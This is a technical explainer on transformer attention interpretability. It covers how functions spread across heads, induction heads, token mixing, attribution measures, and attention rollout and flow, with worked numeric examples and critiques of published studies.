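In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for evidence that one relation is spread over many heads in an 18-layer language model at Anthropic. They trained a stand-in for one attention layer. The stand-in had 100,000 features, each of which moved information according to its own mixture of the layer's attention maps. In a second version, they tied each feature to a single head. At equal accuracy, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features per token, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. A joint description of the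 value vectors in layers 4 and 10 also needed about half as many active features as two separate descriptions, which suggests that functions are spread across layers too.

The researchers treat the comparison between one head and many as moderate evidence, and ask readers to take the whole report as preliminary. Some of the advantage of many heads may come just from the extra freedom to mix maps. The saving across layers may also have another cause, since the residual connection carries much of the same information to both layers.

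Other findings suggest that many functions stay in one head. He et al. estimate that only about 25% of the units they extracted are spread over several heads. They describe one of these in detail, an induction unit that finds an earlier place where "you" followed the current word. Two heads in the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, contribute almost equally to it. But both are induction heads in their own right, so this case looks as much like redundancy as superposition. The induction features in Jermyn et al.'s model also drew mainly on known induction heads.

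### Too few heads or too many?

Theories of why models spread their functions start from opposite premises. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) starts from the limited number of dimensions in a head's keys. Relations that share these dimensions interfere with one another. Dividing the dimensions among several heads reduces the interference, but a head with too few dimensions can't represent a relation properly.

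*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) instead describes a simplified mathematical model with more heads than it needs. About one head per hidden feature is enough, and the remaining softmax heads attend to irrelevant tokens and add noise. Heads can also duplicate each other's roles in small trained models. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), the four heads of a two-layer model formed two pairs, and both heads in each pair had the same role.

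A large model may have too few heads for everything it has learned and still have more than it needs for any one task. Wang and colleagues similarly say that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that parts can look redundant when researchers study only a narrow kind of text. Their three name movers may well differ on other kinds of sentences.

### Splitting heads into smaller units

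If heads are the wrong unit, one remedy is to learn better ones. He and colleagues trained a replacement for each attention layer, which they call low-rank sparse attention. In Pythia-160M, it has about 6,000 units per layer in place of 12 heads, and only 64 of them are active for any token. In Llama-3.1-8B, it has about 32,000 units in place of 32 heads, with 128 active. Each unit writes in a single direction and reads a single number from each token. Its activation at position *i* is

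zᵢ = Aᵢ₁v₁ + Aᵢ₂v₂ + … + Aᵢᵢvᵢ

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight on token *j* and vⱼ is the number read there. Each term in the sum shows how much one token contributed, so the picture includes the values that an ordinary attention map leaves out.

Some of the units are very specific. For the prompt "36+62=", three units in Llama carry the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions, so even with units this specific, the model divides the information about one number among several of them.

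The units did about as well as the features of sparse autoencoders in an automated test of how easy they are to describe. Sparse autoencoders are a standard tool that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Of 24 comparisons, the units scored higher in 6, lower in 3 and tied in 15. But the units belong to a trained imitation of the original, and the imitation may divide the work differently. It also has far more attention maps to read. In the replacement for Pythia, each group of 64 units shares a map, so there are 96 different maps per layer, compared with 12 in the original.

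Researchers can also decompose the original head. Before scaling, the score between two positions is xᵀΩy, where x and y are the vectors at those positions and Ω combines the query and key matrices. Singular value decomposition splits Ω into a sum of terms, each comparing one direction in x with one direction in y. There are at most as many terms as the key vector has dimensions, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) argues that one head can recognise more than 64 kinds of token pair if a few terms account for most of the score, because different pairs can use different combinations of terms.

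In a toy model, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found such sparse scores only when the tokens contained a pair of features that the head was meant to detect. In the Pythia heads that handle the task with "Mary" and "John", the scores generally became sparser during training.

### Tracing a score to pairs of features

Splitting Ω gives directions that people may not be able to interpret. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) instead start from features that people can describe. They use sparse autoencoders to write the vectors at the query and key positions as sums of features. The score then becomes a sum over pairs of one query feature and one key feature, plus terms for a constant bias and for whatever the features fail to capture.

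The invented head from the first section gave "cat" a score of 4 in the row for "slept". Suppose 3 of those 4 points come from a "verb" feature pairing with a "noun" feature, and 1 comes from two position features that mark neighbouring words. The head then mostly links verbs to nouns. If the numbers were swapped, it would mostly attend one word back, but the attention map would be the same.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method often finds several reasons for one attention weight. One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops after "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". In the heads that make this link, the feature for "Mary" matches a feature for the token after "Mary", and a feature for the names of aunts and uncles matches itself. The two matches contribute independently to the attention score, and the heads also have a general bias towards names.

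The method also shows how widely the model spreads a relation. In a simpler prompt with "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to suppress the aunt-and-uncle feature in the keys of selected heads, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, before the model could no longer recall "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to suppress the feature in fewer than half as many. They suspect that without this freezing, later heads start attending to "Sally" and compensate for the suppressed ones, as the backup heads do in GPT-2.

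Two sets of heads in the same model resemble the name movers and the heads that oppose them. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set attends from "yellow" to "banana", and the model answers yes. When the colour in the question is red, a different set attends from "red" to "banana", and the model answers no. Kamath and colleagues flipped the answer from yes to no by replacing the "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads. Some heads attend from the colour to the fruit in both cases, so the answer depends on which heads do so.

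The method explains attention scores better than attention weights. A weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens in the row, and the method has no automatic way to find the features that gave those tokens lower scores. The examples are also individual prompts. Kamath and colleagues name each head after its role in one prompt, and don't expect it to play only that role in others.

### One head or the average

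A bright cell in one head's map is a reason to investigate. Running the head on other kinds of text can reveal its other functions, and checking whether its output raises or lowers the score of the attended word can show whether it is a negative head. A map with no trace of a relation is much weaker evidence, since the model may track the relation in other heads or only in a combination of them.

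Averaging the heads of a layer avoids choosing one, but it dilutes whatever a few heads do. If two heads give "Mary" a weight of 0.59 and the other ten give it none, the average is about 0.10. Voita and colleagues objected to averaging because it treats all heads as equally important. An average also doesn't show whether a head makes the name it attends to more or less likely as the output. Layer 11 of GPT-2 small contains both a name mover and a negative name mover, and averaging counts the attention of both in favour of "Mary".

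With superposition, averaging the attention weights over heads can reverse the ranking of the words. In the example of the two heads that cancel, "the" gets an average weight of 0.75 and "cat" gets 0.25, although the layer passes on information only from "cat".

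## Why do the maps of later layers stop pointing at words?

In the first layer, the column labelled "cat" in an attention map stands for a vector that encodes only the word "cat" and its position. From the second layer on, the same column stands for a vector to which earlier heads have added information from other tokens. This process is called token mixing. As a result, a head in layer 8 that attends to position 5 does not necessarily use information from word 5.

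In the invented head's map without the causal mask, "cat" gives a weight of 0.58 to "the". After this layer, the vector at "cat" contains its old content plus a mixture in which "the" has the largest weight. Suppose a second-layer head gives "cat" a weight of 1 in the row for "slept". That row has one bright cell, at "cat", but the vector the head copies from also contains information from "the". How much of that information the head copies depends on the value vectors, which neither map shows.

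### A rule that takes two heads

Mixing affects where later heads attend as well as what they copy. The clearest example is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely to follow the next A. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the mechanism in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, using two-layer decoders without MLPs.

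Take a start marker followed by "the cat slept and the", where the pattern suggests "cat" as the next word.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends one position back from every token and copies what is there. The vector at "cat" now also records that "the" came before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the last "the" and its keys from the records of what came before. Only the key at "cat" matches.
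3. The induction head attends to "cat" and copies it to the last position, which raises the score of "cat" as the next token.

| Token | Previous-token head attends to | Record in the key | Match with the last "the"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the (first) | start marker | "after the start" | no |
| cat | the (first) | "after *the*" | yes |
| slept | cat | "after *cat*" | no |
| and | slept | "after *slept*" | no |
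| the (last) | and | "after *and*" | no |

The previous-token head's map is the usual bright line beside the diagonal. In the induction head's map, the last row has a bright cell at "cat" and almost nothing at the first "the". From that map alone, a reader might conclude that the head links determiners to nouns.

Changing the words would expose the mistake. If "dog" replaced "cat", an ideal induction head would attend to the same position and predict "dog". If "a" replaced the first "the", the head would have no match and would attend to the start marker instead. The first "the" therefore determines where the head attends, even though its cell in the map is dark. Elhage and colleagues call induction heads an "object lesson" in how attention patterns can both inform and mislead.

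They also tested the heads on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. They later found a bug in the code behind one diagram, and the corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the two-head account simplifies even this small model.

A single layer can't follow the induction rule because an attention score in the first layer depends only on the two tokens it links. The rule also needs the token before the attended one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

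k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

where *s* is a learned number between 0 and 1. They then measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Ordinary one-layer models never gain much on this measure, but those with blended keys did, and models with more layers gained earlier in training. This is good evidence that the missing ingredient was information about the preceding token.

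### Keys, queries and values

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways an earlier head can feed a later one. The earlier head's output can enter the later head's keys, as in the induction example, or its queries, and both change where the later head attends. It can also enter the later head's values, which changes what the later head copies.

An earlier head's effect on a later head reduces to a product of their attention maps only when it passes through the later head's values. If one previous-token head feeds another this way, multiplying their maps gives the map of a "virtual" head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues speculate that this is why they often see heads that attend one token back but not two. When the effect passes through the keys or queries, the earlier head helps set the later head's attention weights, so multiplying the maps doesn't capture its effect.

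In larger models, heads can match on more than the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues gave a 13-billion-parameter model lines of words that each followed one of several templates and ended with a colon and the template's number. At the colons, one induction head put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the same template. For "January bird", it mostly attended to "April fish" rather than "grey bird". A colon contains no month or animal, so earlier layers must have moved information about the line to that position.

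Later heads also make use of mixing within a word. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes induction heads that attend to the last token of a multi-token word and copy the whole word. The map would show attention to a fragment, such as a word ending, although the head copies the meaning of the whole word. These heads work alongside ordinary induction heads, which copy token by token. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the ordinary heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

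The evidence that induction heads matter is stronger in small models than in large ones. Removing them from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens, but Olsson and colleagues had no removal experiments for their largest models.

### Counting the routes

Information can take many routes from the input to the last layer. In each layer, it can pass through one of the heads or stay where it is on the residual connection. BERT-base has 12 heads per layer, so there are 13 options in each of its 12 layers, and 13¹² ≈ 23 trillion routes. GLM-5 has 78 layers of 64 heads, so its number of routes has 142 digits.

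Only one of BERT's routes avoids every head, 144 use one head, and 9,504 use two, but about 94% of all routes use ten or more. One head's map therefore usually describes only one of many steps in a route. These counts leave out the MLPs, which transform the information between steps.

Most of these routes may carry very little. Elhage and colleagues froze all the attention patterns in a two-layer model and removed the routes through two heads in a row. This had only a small effect, though they expect such routes to matter more in larger models. Because the patterns were frozen, the experiment covers only routes through the values. It leaves out how induction heads in the same kind of model depend on an earlier head through their keys.

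Barbero and colleagues connect the routes to mixing with a bound on how much a small change to input token *i* can affect the vector at position *j* after *L* layers:

sensitivity ≤ Cᴸ × (sum over all routes from *i* to *j* of the product of the weights along the route)

Here a route is a sequence of positions, one per layer. The weight of each step is the sum of the attention weights of all heads, plus a term for the residual connection when the position stays the same. C is a constant that limits how much any layer can amplify a change. The bound grows with the number of strong routes, so it helps explain how attention sinks slow mixing, because attention to the start token leaves less weight for routes between other tokens. But Barbero and colleagues also hold the attention weights fixed in their derivation, which leaves out any effect a token has on where later heads attend.

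### How much of a vector comes from its own token?

The number of routes doesn't tell us how strongly a trained model mixes its tokens. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this in BERT-base with 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset, which contain 58 tokens each on average. Their method, Hidden Token Attribution, computes how sensitive the vector at position *j* in some layer is to each input token. It then turns the sensitivities into shares:

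share of token *i* = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

where xᵢ is the input vector of token *i* and eⱼ is the vector at position *j* in the chosen layer. The double bars stand for the size of the gradient, and the shares at each position sum to 1.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
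| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After one layer, less than a third of a typical vector's sensitivity is to its own token. An even split over 58 tokens would give each about 1.7%, and a vector's own token still has roughly six times that share after the last layer. For most positions, it remains the largest single contributor. Much of the rest comes from close neighbours, although distant tokens contribute more in the deeper layers.

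Clark and colleagues found that direct objects attend to their verbs in one head of layer 8. By that layer, a position's own token contributes a median of between 10.7% and 14.4% of the representation there. The head picks out the verb's position, but the information it takes from there could come from the verb, its subject or the rest of the phrase. Brunner and colleagues list Clark and colleagues' study among those whose conclusions may be worth re-examining.

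### Small share, recoverable token

Brunner and colleagues also tested whether the original token can be recovered from the vector at its position. They trained a linear map to turn each later vector back into an input vector, then picked the closest token from the same sentence. Even in BERT's last layer, this method identified 93% of tokens correctly.

Choosing among the tokens of one sentence is much easier than choosing from the entire vocabulary. The input vectors also encode position, which could help. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains the result, citing earlier evidence that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3.

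A token can be recoverable from a vector even when its share is small, so 93% recovery is compatible with a median share of 10.7%. If another token has a larger share at 30% of positions and recovery fails at only 7%, then the original token is recoverable despite having a smaller share at no fewer than 23% of positions. For example, a vector might have ten entries, with "cat" setting the first and nine other tokens setting one each. If the vector is equally sensitive to all ten tokens, "cat" has a share of 10%, yet the first entry identifies it perfectly.

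The share measures how strongly a vector responds to small changes, and recovery measures whether the token can still be identified from it. Neither measures which parts of the vector a later head uses. Two heads could have the same attention map and still copy different information. In the ten-entry example, a head whose value matrix reads only the first entry copies only "cat", while a head that reads the other nine copies everything else.

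Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard decoders, under mild conditions, different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors at the last token. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same vector. They also built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from the vectors at every position in a layer.

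With a causal mask, the vector at position 5 depends only on the first five tokens, so it is the same vector the model would compute last if the text ended there. If the theorem applies, the final-layer vector at position 5 identifies words 1 to 4 as well as word 5. Being able to recover word 5 is therefore a poor reason to treat the column as word 5, because the same argument would let us label it with any of the earlier words. The theorem also counts two vectors as different however small the gap between them. Real models store numbers with limited precision, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that rounding them to a few values can break the guarantee.

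### Comparing attention with attribution

If later vectors are mixtures, a head's attention weights should match the influence of the input words less closely in deeper layers. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, tested this by applying Hidden Token Attribution to each head's output on 1,800 examples from a dataset of sentence pairs. They limited the examples to 64 tokens because in longer inputs different attention weights can produce the same head output.

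They first calculated attribution to the vectors that enter the head's own layer. This agreed well with attention: the correlation exceeded 0.85 for 90% of the heads. They then calculated attribution all the way back to the input tokens. After only four layers, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25. (These are ordinary correlations. The rank correlations also fell, with a median below 0.25 in the last layer.)

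The first comparison makes the second more convincing because it shows that the method can reproduce attention when there is no earlier mixing. However, gradients only approximate the effect of a change, and the approximation may get worse over many layers. Gradients can also miss the induction rule. The sensitivity of an attention weight *p* to its own score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. Elhage and colleagues point out that when an induction head attends with near certainty, gradients will attribute little importance to the token before the attended one, even though it determined the match. Some of the gap between attention and attribution may therefore come from the attribution method.

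In BERT, for example, early heads attend mostly to earlier tokens and later heads mostly to later ones, but attribution to the input is much more even between the two directions, especially after layer 4. Pascual and colleagues explain that later tokens already contain earlier context, so a head that attends forward also collects information from earlier tokens.

Heads that attend to [SEP] also look different under attribution, which traces their output back to words across the input. Pascual and colleagues conclude that BERT stores general context at [SEP]. This seems to contradict the view of Clark and colleagues that attention to [SEP] is a no-op, but they may both be right. Attribution shares sum to 1 even for a head whose output is close to zero, so the vector at [SEP] may contain general context without the model relying much on what these heads copy from it.

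### Mixing in current language models

Newer decoders, which are usually larger than BERT and attend only to the current and preceding tokens, also mix information heavily across tokens. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) uses 262,144 text samples to estimate how much information the vectors of Llama 3.2-1B contain. At a given position, vectors in deeper layers contain more information. Within a layer, the amount grows with the number of preceding tokens and then levels off, which happens later in deeper layers. This is consistent with each layer adding context until the vector has little room for more.

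The rate of mixing also varies with depth. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) covers models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters and proposes three phases: broad mixing in the early layers, limited mixing in the middle while sinks dominate, and selective refinement at the end. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports the same sequence in its baseline, an ordinary Transformer. Even if the sinks fade in the last layers and the maps highlight individual tokens again, those tokens' vectors still contain the context they gathered earlier.

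In a decoder, much of the relevant information ends up at the last position. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, used ten-word windows to measure how much a prediction depends on the vector at each position in four decoders, including Llama-3-8B. In early layers, the last two words' positions accounted for about 30% to 40% of the total. This share rose with depth, and in the final layer nearly everything depended on the last position. The final-layer result is inevitable because only the last vector produces the prediction, but the shift toward that position happens over many layers.

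When Rahimi and colleagues scrambled the words, the profiles barely changed, so they mostly reflect position. *KVComm* (2025) supports the general pattern more directly, by removing or keeping the vectors of individual tokens in two Llama models and showing that the last token's vector matters most in the later layers. Information from an early word may already have reached the last position by then, so the word can decide a prediction even if the last row of every late map gives the word's own position almost no weight.

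## How do attention rollout and attention flow turn many maps into one?

If the columns of a late attention map stand for mixtures of words, the maps of the layers below can help show what went into each mixture. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two methods for this, attention rollout and attention flow. Both use only the attention weights, which they represent as a graph with a node for every position in every layer and an edge wherever a position attends to one in the layer below. Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes along an edge, while attention flow treats it as the maximum that could pass.

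### Rollout, step by step

Take "the cat slept" again, this time in an invented model with two layers and new numbers. Rollout has three steps.

**1. Average the heads.** In each layer, add up the maps of all the heads and divide by the number of heads. Call the result W. Suppose the averages are these:

| Row | the | cat | slept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, the | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, cat | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
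| Layer 1, slept | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, slept | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The other two rows of layer 2 don't affect the result for "slept".

**2. Add the residual connection.** If V stands for the vectors that enter a layer, and we ignore the value matrices and the MLP, the residual connection makes the new vectors V + WV = (W + I)V. Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of W + I sum to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve them:

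A = 0.5W + 0.5I

The factor of one half makes the rows sum to 1 again, and it is not measured from the model. In the example, the layer 1 rows become (1, 0, 0) for "the", (0.4, 0.6, 0) for "cat" and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for "slept". The layer 2 row for "slept" becomes (0.05, 0.40, 0.55).

**3. Multiply the matrices.** Going from the first layer to the last, multiply each new matrix by the product so far, which gives R = A_L … A₂A₁ for L layers. The row for "slept" is

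0.05 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.40 × (0.4, 0.6, 0) + 0.55 × (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) = (0.265, 0.295, 0.44)

In layer 2, the largest raw attention weight from "slept" is 0.8, on "cat". Rollout ranks "slept" itself first. It ranks "cat" barely ahead of "the" because, under rollout's assumptions, 40% of the content of the vector at "cat" already came from "the" in layer 1.

### A sum over paths

Multiplying matrices is a quick way to add up paths. A path starts at a position in the last layer and goes down one layer at a time to an input token. Its weight is the product of the weights along its edges. Rollout from one position to one token is the sum of these products over all the paths between them. Six paths in the example have a weight above zero:

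| Path from "slept" in layer 2 | Edge weights | Product | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| via "the" to "the" | 0.05, 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| via "cat" to "the" | 0.40, 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| via "slept" to "the" | 0.55, 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| via "cat" to "cat" | 0.40, 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| via "slept" to "cat" | 0.55, 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| via "slept" to "slept" | 0.55, 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The products for "the" add up to 0.265, those for "cat" add up to 0.295, and the single product for "slept" is 0.44. With three tokens and 12 layers, up to 3¹¹ = 177,147 paths connect each pair, but computing the matrix product takes only eleven matrix multiplications.

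Barbero and colleagues use a similar sum, but only as an upper bound on how much a token could affect a later vector. Rollout uses the sum as the token's actual share of that vector.

### Flow, with the same numbers

Attention flow uses the same graph and matrices A but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe, the most it can carry. A maximum flow algorithm finds the largest amount that can flow between a position and an input token, given that whatever enters a node between them must also leave it. Abnar and Zuidema use this amount as the token's score.

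A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so we use the smallest weight along it instead of the product. Adding up the last column of the table for each token gives 0.55 for "the", 0.50 for "cat" and 0.55 for "slept". Addition works here because no two paths to the same token share a pipe. In deeper networks they do, so the algorithm has to keep the total through each pipe within its capacity.

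The three scores sum to 1.60 rather than 1 because we calculate each token's score separately, with the full capacity of every pipe available each time. For example, the pipe of 0.40 between "slept" and "cat" counts in full towards both "the" and "cat". The scores aren't shares of a total, so we can't read 0.55 as "55% of the information".

"Cat" came first in raw attention and second in rollout, but it comes last in flow. One reason the two methods differ is that rollout multiplies the weights along a path, so the result shrinks with depth, while flow limits a path by its smallest weight, which doesn't have to shrink. A path through six layers with a weight of 0.5 at every step has a product of about 0.016 and a minimum of 0.5. Consistent with this, Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout concentrates on fewer tokens, while flow gives similar scores to a set of tokens.

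Flow is also much more expensive. For a model with *d* layers and an input of *n* tokens, Abnar and Zuidema state costs on the order of *d·n²* for rollout and *d²·n⁴* for flow. Doubling the length of the text then multiplies the cost of rollout by 4 and that of flow by 16. (The figure for rollout fits the calculation of a single row, such as the one for [CLS]. Ordinary multiplication of the full matrices takes about *n³* steps per layer.)

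*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) suggests heuristics that trade accuracy for speed in large models, such as skipping some inner layers, merging layers by averaging their weights, or joining tokens like "predict" and "ed" into one node.

Both methods can also be used to examine a single head. In an appendix, Abnar and Zuidema multiply the chosen head's map by the rollout of all the layers below it, in which the heads remain combined. This accounts for the contributions of every earlier head to the vectors that the chosen head reads. Metzger and colleagues also try following one head number through all the layers. They report that the results were often easy to interpret, but caution that heads with the same number in different layers can have independent tasks.

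### One flow per token, or one for all?

Running a separate calculation for each token avoids an ambiguity. Suppose we instead computed one flow from "slept" to all three input tokens at once. At most 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.55 = 1 can leave "slept". One flow that reaches this maximum sends 0.55 to "the", nothing to "cat" and 0.45 to "slept". Another sends 0.05 to "the", 0.50 to "cat" and 0.45 to "slept". Neither exceeds any capacity, so the score of "cat" could be anything from 0 to 0.50, depending on which solution the software returns.

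*Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) reports that such ties are frequent in practice. The ambiguity also undermines the best-known theoretical argument for attention flow. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) argues that a token's flow is its Shapley value. Shapley values come from a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff among players, which gives each player the amount it adds to the payoff, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. The rule guarantees, for example, that a player that never adds anything receives zero. The paper also argues that rollout values can't be Shapley values, and takes these results as a reason to prefer flow.

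Their proof assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Metzger and colleagues object that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. In the example, "cat" adds 0.50 to the total flow if it joins first, 0.10 if it joins after "the", and nothing if it joins after both other tokens. Averaging each token's additions over all orders gives Shapley values of 0.30 for "the", 0.25 for "cat" and 0.45 for "slept", which match neither the flow scores nor the rollout scores.

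Metzger and colleagues repair the claim by computing a separate flow for each token and defining the payoff as the sum of these flows. As they say, each flow is then a Shapley value almost by definition. This gives little reason to trust the resulting map, because the Shapley guarantees cover how a method divides the flow among the tokens, and would hold even if the attention weights had nothing to do with the model's output.

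### The original test

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on their singular-or-plural verb task. They trained an encoder with 6 layers, 8 heads per layer and vectors of 128 entries, and it got 96% of cases right. For 2,000 test sentences, they took the [CLS] row at each layer and ranked the tokens by raw attention, by rollout and by flow. The table gives the average rank correlation between each of these rankings and the scores from blank-out and input gradients.

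| | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Blank-out* | | | | | | |
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| *Input gradients* | | | | | | |
| Raw attention | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
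| Flow | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

At layer 6, where [CLS] feeds the classifier, rollout and flow both match blank-out far better than raw attention does. Their advantage is smaller when the comparison is with gradients, where rollout scores 0.54 and flow 0.61, compared with 0.46 for raw attention.

But raw attention in layer 1 already reaches 0.69 with blank-out, almost as high as anything else in the table. In this model, looking only at the first map would have worked about as well as combining all six layers. With gradients, layer 1 also matches rollout (0.53 and 0.54), though not flow. Nobody would know in advance to look at layer 1, so the methods aren't useless. Still, the fair comparison is with the best single layer, and the gain over that layer is small.

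At layer 1, rollout's correlation with blank-out is 0.32, compared with 0.69 for raw attention. There are no earlier layers to multiply, so the two methods differ only by the identity matrix that rollout adds. Adding it halves every weight in the [CLS] row except that of [CLS] itself, which rises to at least 0.5. The other tokens keep their order, so the drop must come from [CLS] moving to the top of its own ranking, and the agreement on the actual words may not have changed. Leaving [CLS] out of the comparison would have given a clearer picture of every layer.

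Abnar and Zuidema call flow more reliable than rollout. That holds in the middle layers (0.70 against 0.51 with blank-out at layer 3) and with gradients, but in the last layer the two methods score about the same on blank-out. For anyone who only wants the final [CLS] row, this table is weak evidence that flow is worth the extra computation.

The task was also favourable because the answer usually depends on one word, the subject, and the model had learned only this task. Abnar and Zuidema included no baseline that ignores attention, such as ranking nouns above other words, so we can't tell how hard a correlation of 0.7 is to reach. The results also vary a lot between sentences, by roughly ±0.25 around the averages for rollout and flow.

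### A less favourable task, and some single sentences

Abnar and Zuidema ran a second, smaller test with DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, which had been further trained to tell positive sentences from negative ones. On 100 examples, all three methods correlated only weakly with input gradients in the last layer, at 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The small lead of rollout and flow could be chance, because the correlations vary by about 0.2 between examples, which makes an average over 100 examples uncertain by about 0.02.

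The paper doesn't explain why the methods do so much worse here. The sentiment of a sentence often depends on several words together, so a ranking of single tokens may describe it poorly. The gradients could also be a poor measure of importance, since there was no blank-out test on this model to compare them with. Either way, the figures of 0.7 from the first test don't carry over to a pretrained model on a common task.

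The individual example sentences are more encouraging, though there are only a few. The model misclassified "here the NNS differ in that the female", where NNS stands for a plural noun. Rollout and flow both highlight this noun, although it isn't the subject of the missing verb. Replacing it with a singular name changes the model's answer, so both methods highlighted a real cause of the error. In "the article on NNP large systems", both methods highlight the singular subject, "article", but also the plural "systems". The model got this one right, but we couldn't tell from the maps alone which of the two words it relied on.

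"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tests the methods on BERT by masking a pronoun and comparing the probabilities of "his" and "her". In "The author talked to Sara about [mask] book", rollout and flow both fit the model's choice, but raw attention in the last layer does not. In "Mary convinced John of [mask] love", only flow fits. Judging the fit this way assumes that a model which chooses "her" must have attended more to the woman. A person would expect the model to work that way, so the examples are evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

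Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because the approximation relies on many simplifying assumptions. They tested only encoders and warn that on decoders both methods would be biased towards the first tokens.

Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, used attention flow to study why translation models sometimes drop a "not". They traced the flow from the decoder's layers back to the source words to check whether information about the negation was lost on the way. They found no deficiency that could help to detect or fix the errors, and concluded that a lack of transferred information isn't the simple cause. This conclusion follows only if attention flow measures the transfer correctly.

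### From a row to a heat map

Rollout has been used mainly on images. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) follows the typical steps. It averages the 12 heads in each layer of a Vision Transformer, adds the identity matrix, rescales the rows and multiplies the layers' matrices together. It then enlarges the [CLS] row's 14 by 14 grid of patch weights to 224 by 224 pixels and rescales the values so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1. InterpretDL, a software library for explaining models, does much the same.

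The stretching hides how much the patches differ. If every patch had a weight between 0.0040 and 0.0044, the heat map would still run from the darkest colour to the brightest.

Rollout also needs a [CLS] row to read. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) omits rollout for Swin-Tiny, an image model that has no class token and computes attention only within windows, so its maps define no path across the whole picture. For ordinary Vision Transformers, the same study describes rollout as "a first-order property of the decision itself". This seems too strong, because rollout ends at the [CLS] vector and never uses the classifier's weights. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, it gives the same heat map whichever animal we ask about. *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*, the guide to a software package for rollout, says that we can't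 tell from the map whether the network used the highlighted places for its final classification.

### Common variants

The same package lets users replace the average over heads with the maximum or the minimum. In the earlier example, where only two of twelve heads attend to "Mary", the maximum is 0.59 and the minimum is 0, compared with an average of about 0.10. The maximum preserves attention that appears in only a few heads, but it also preserves the strongest attention sink in any head. The minimum keeps only the attention that all heads share.

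Another setting discards the smallest weights in every layer before multiplying. The guide's example discards the smallest 90%. *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)* recommends the minimum, or the maximum together with discarding, because the pictures look better. It supports this with sample images but no measurements.

*Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) still averages across heads, but in models that combine images and text, it gives more weight to heads that attend strongly to the image.

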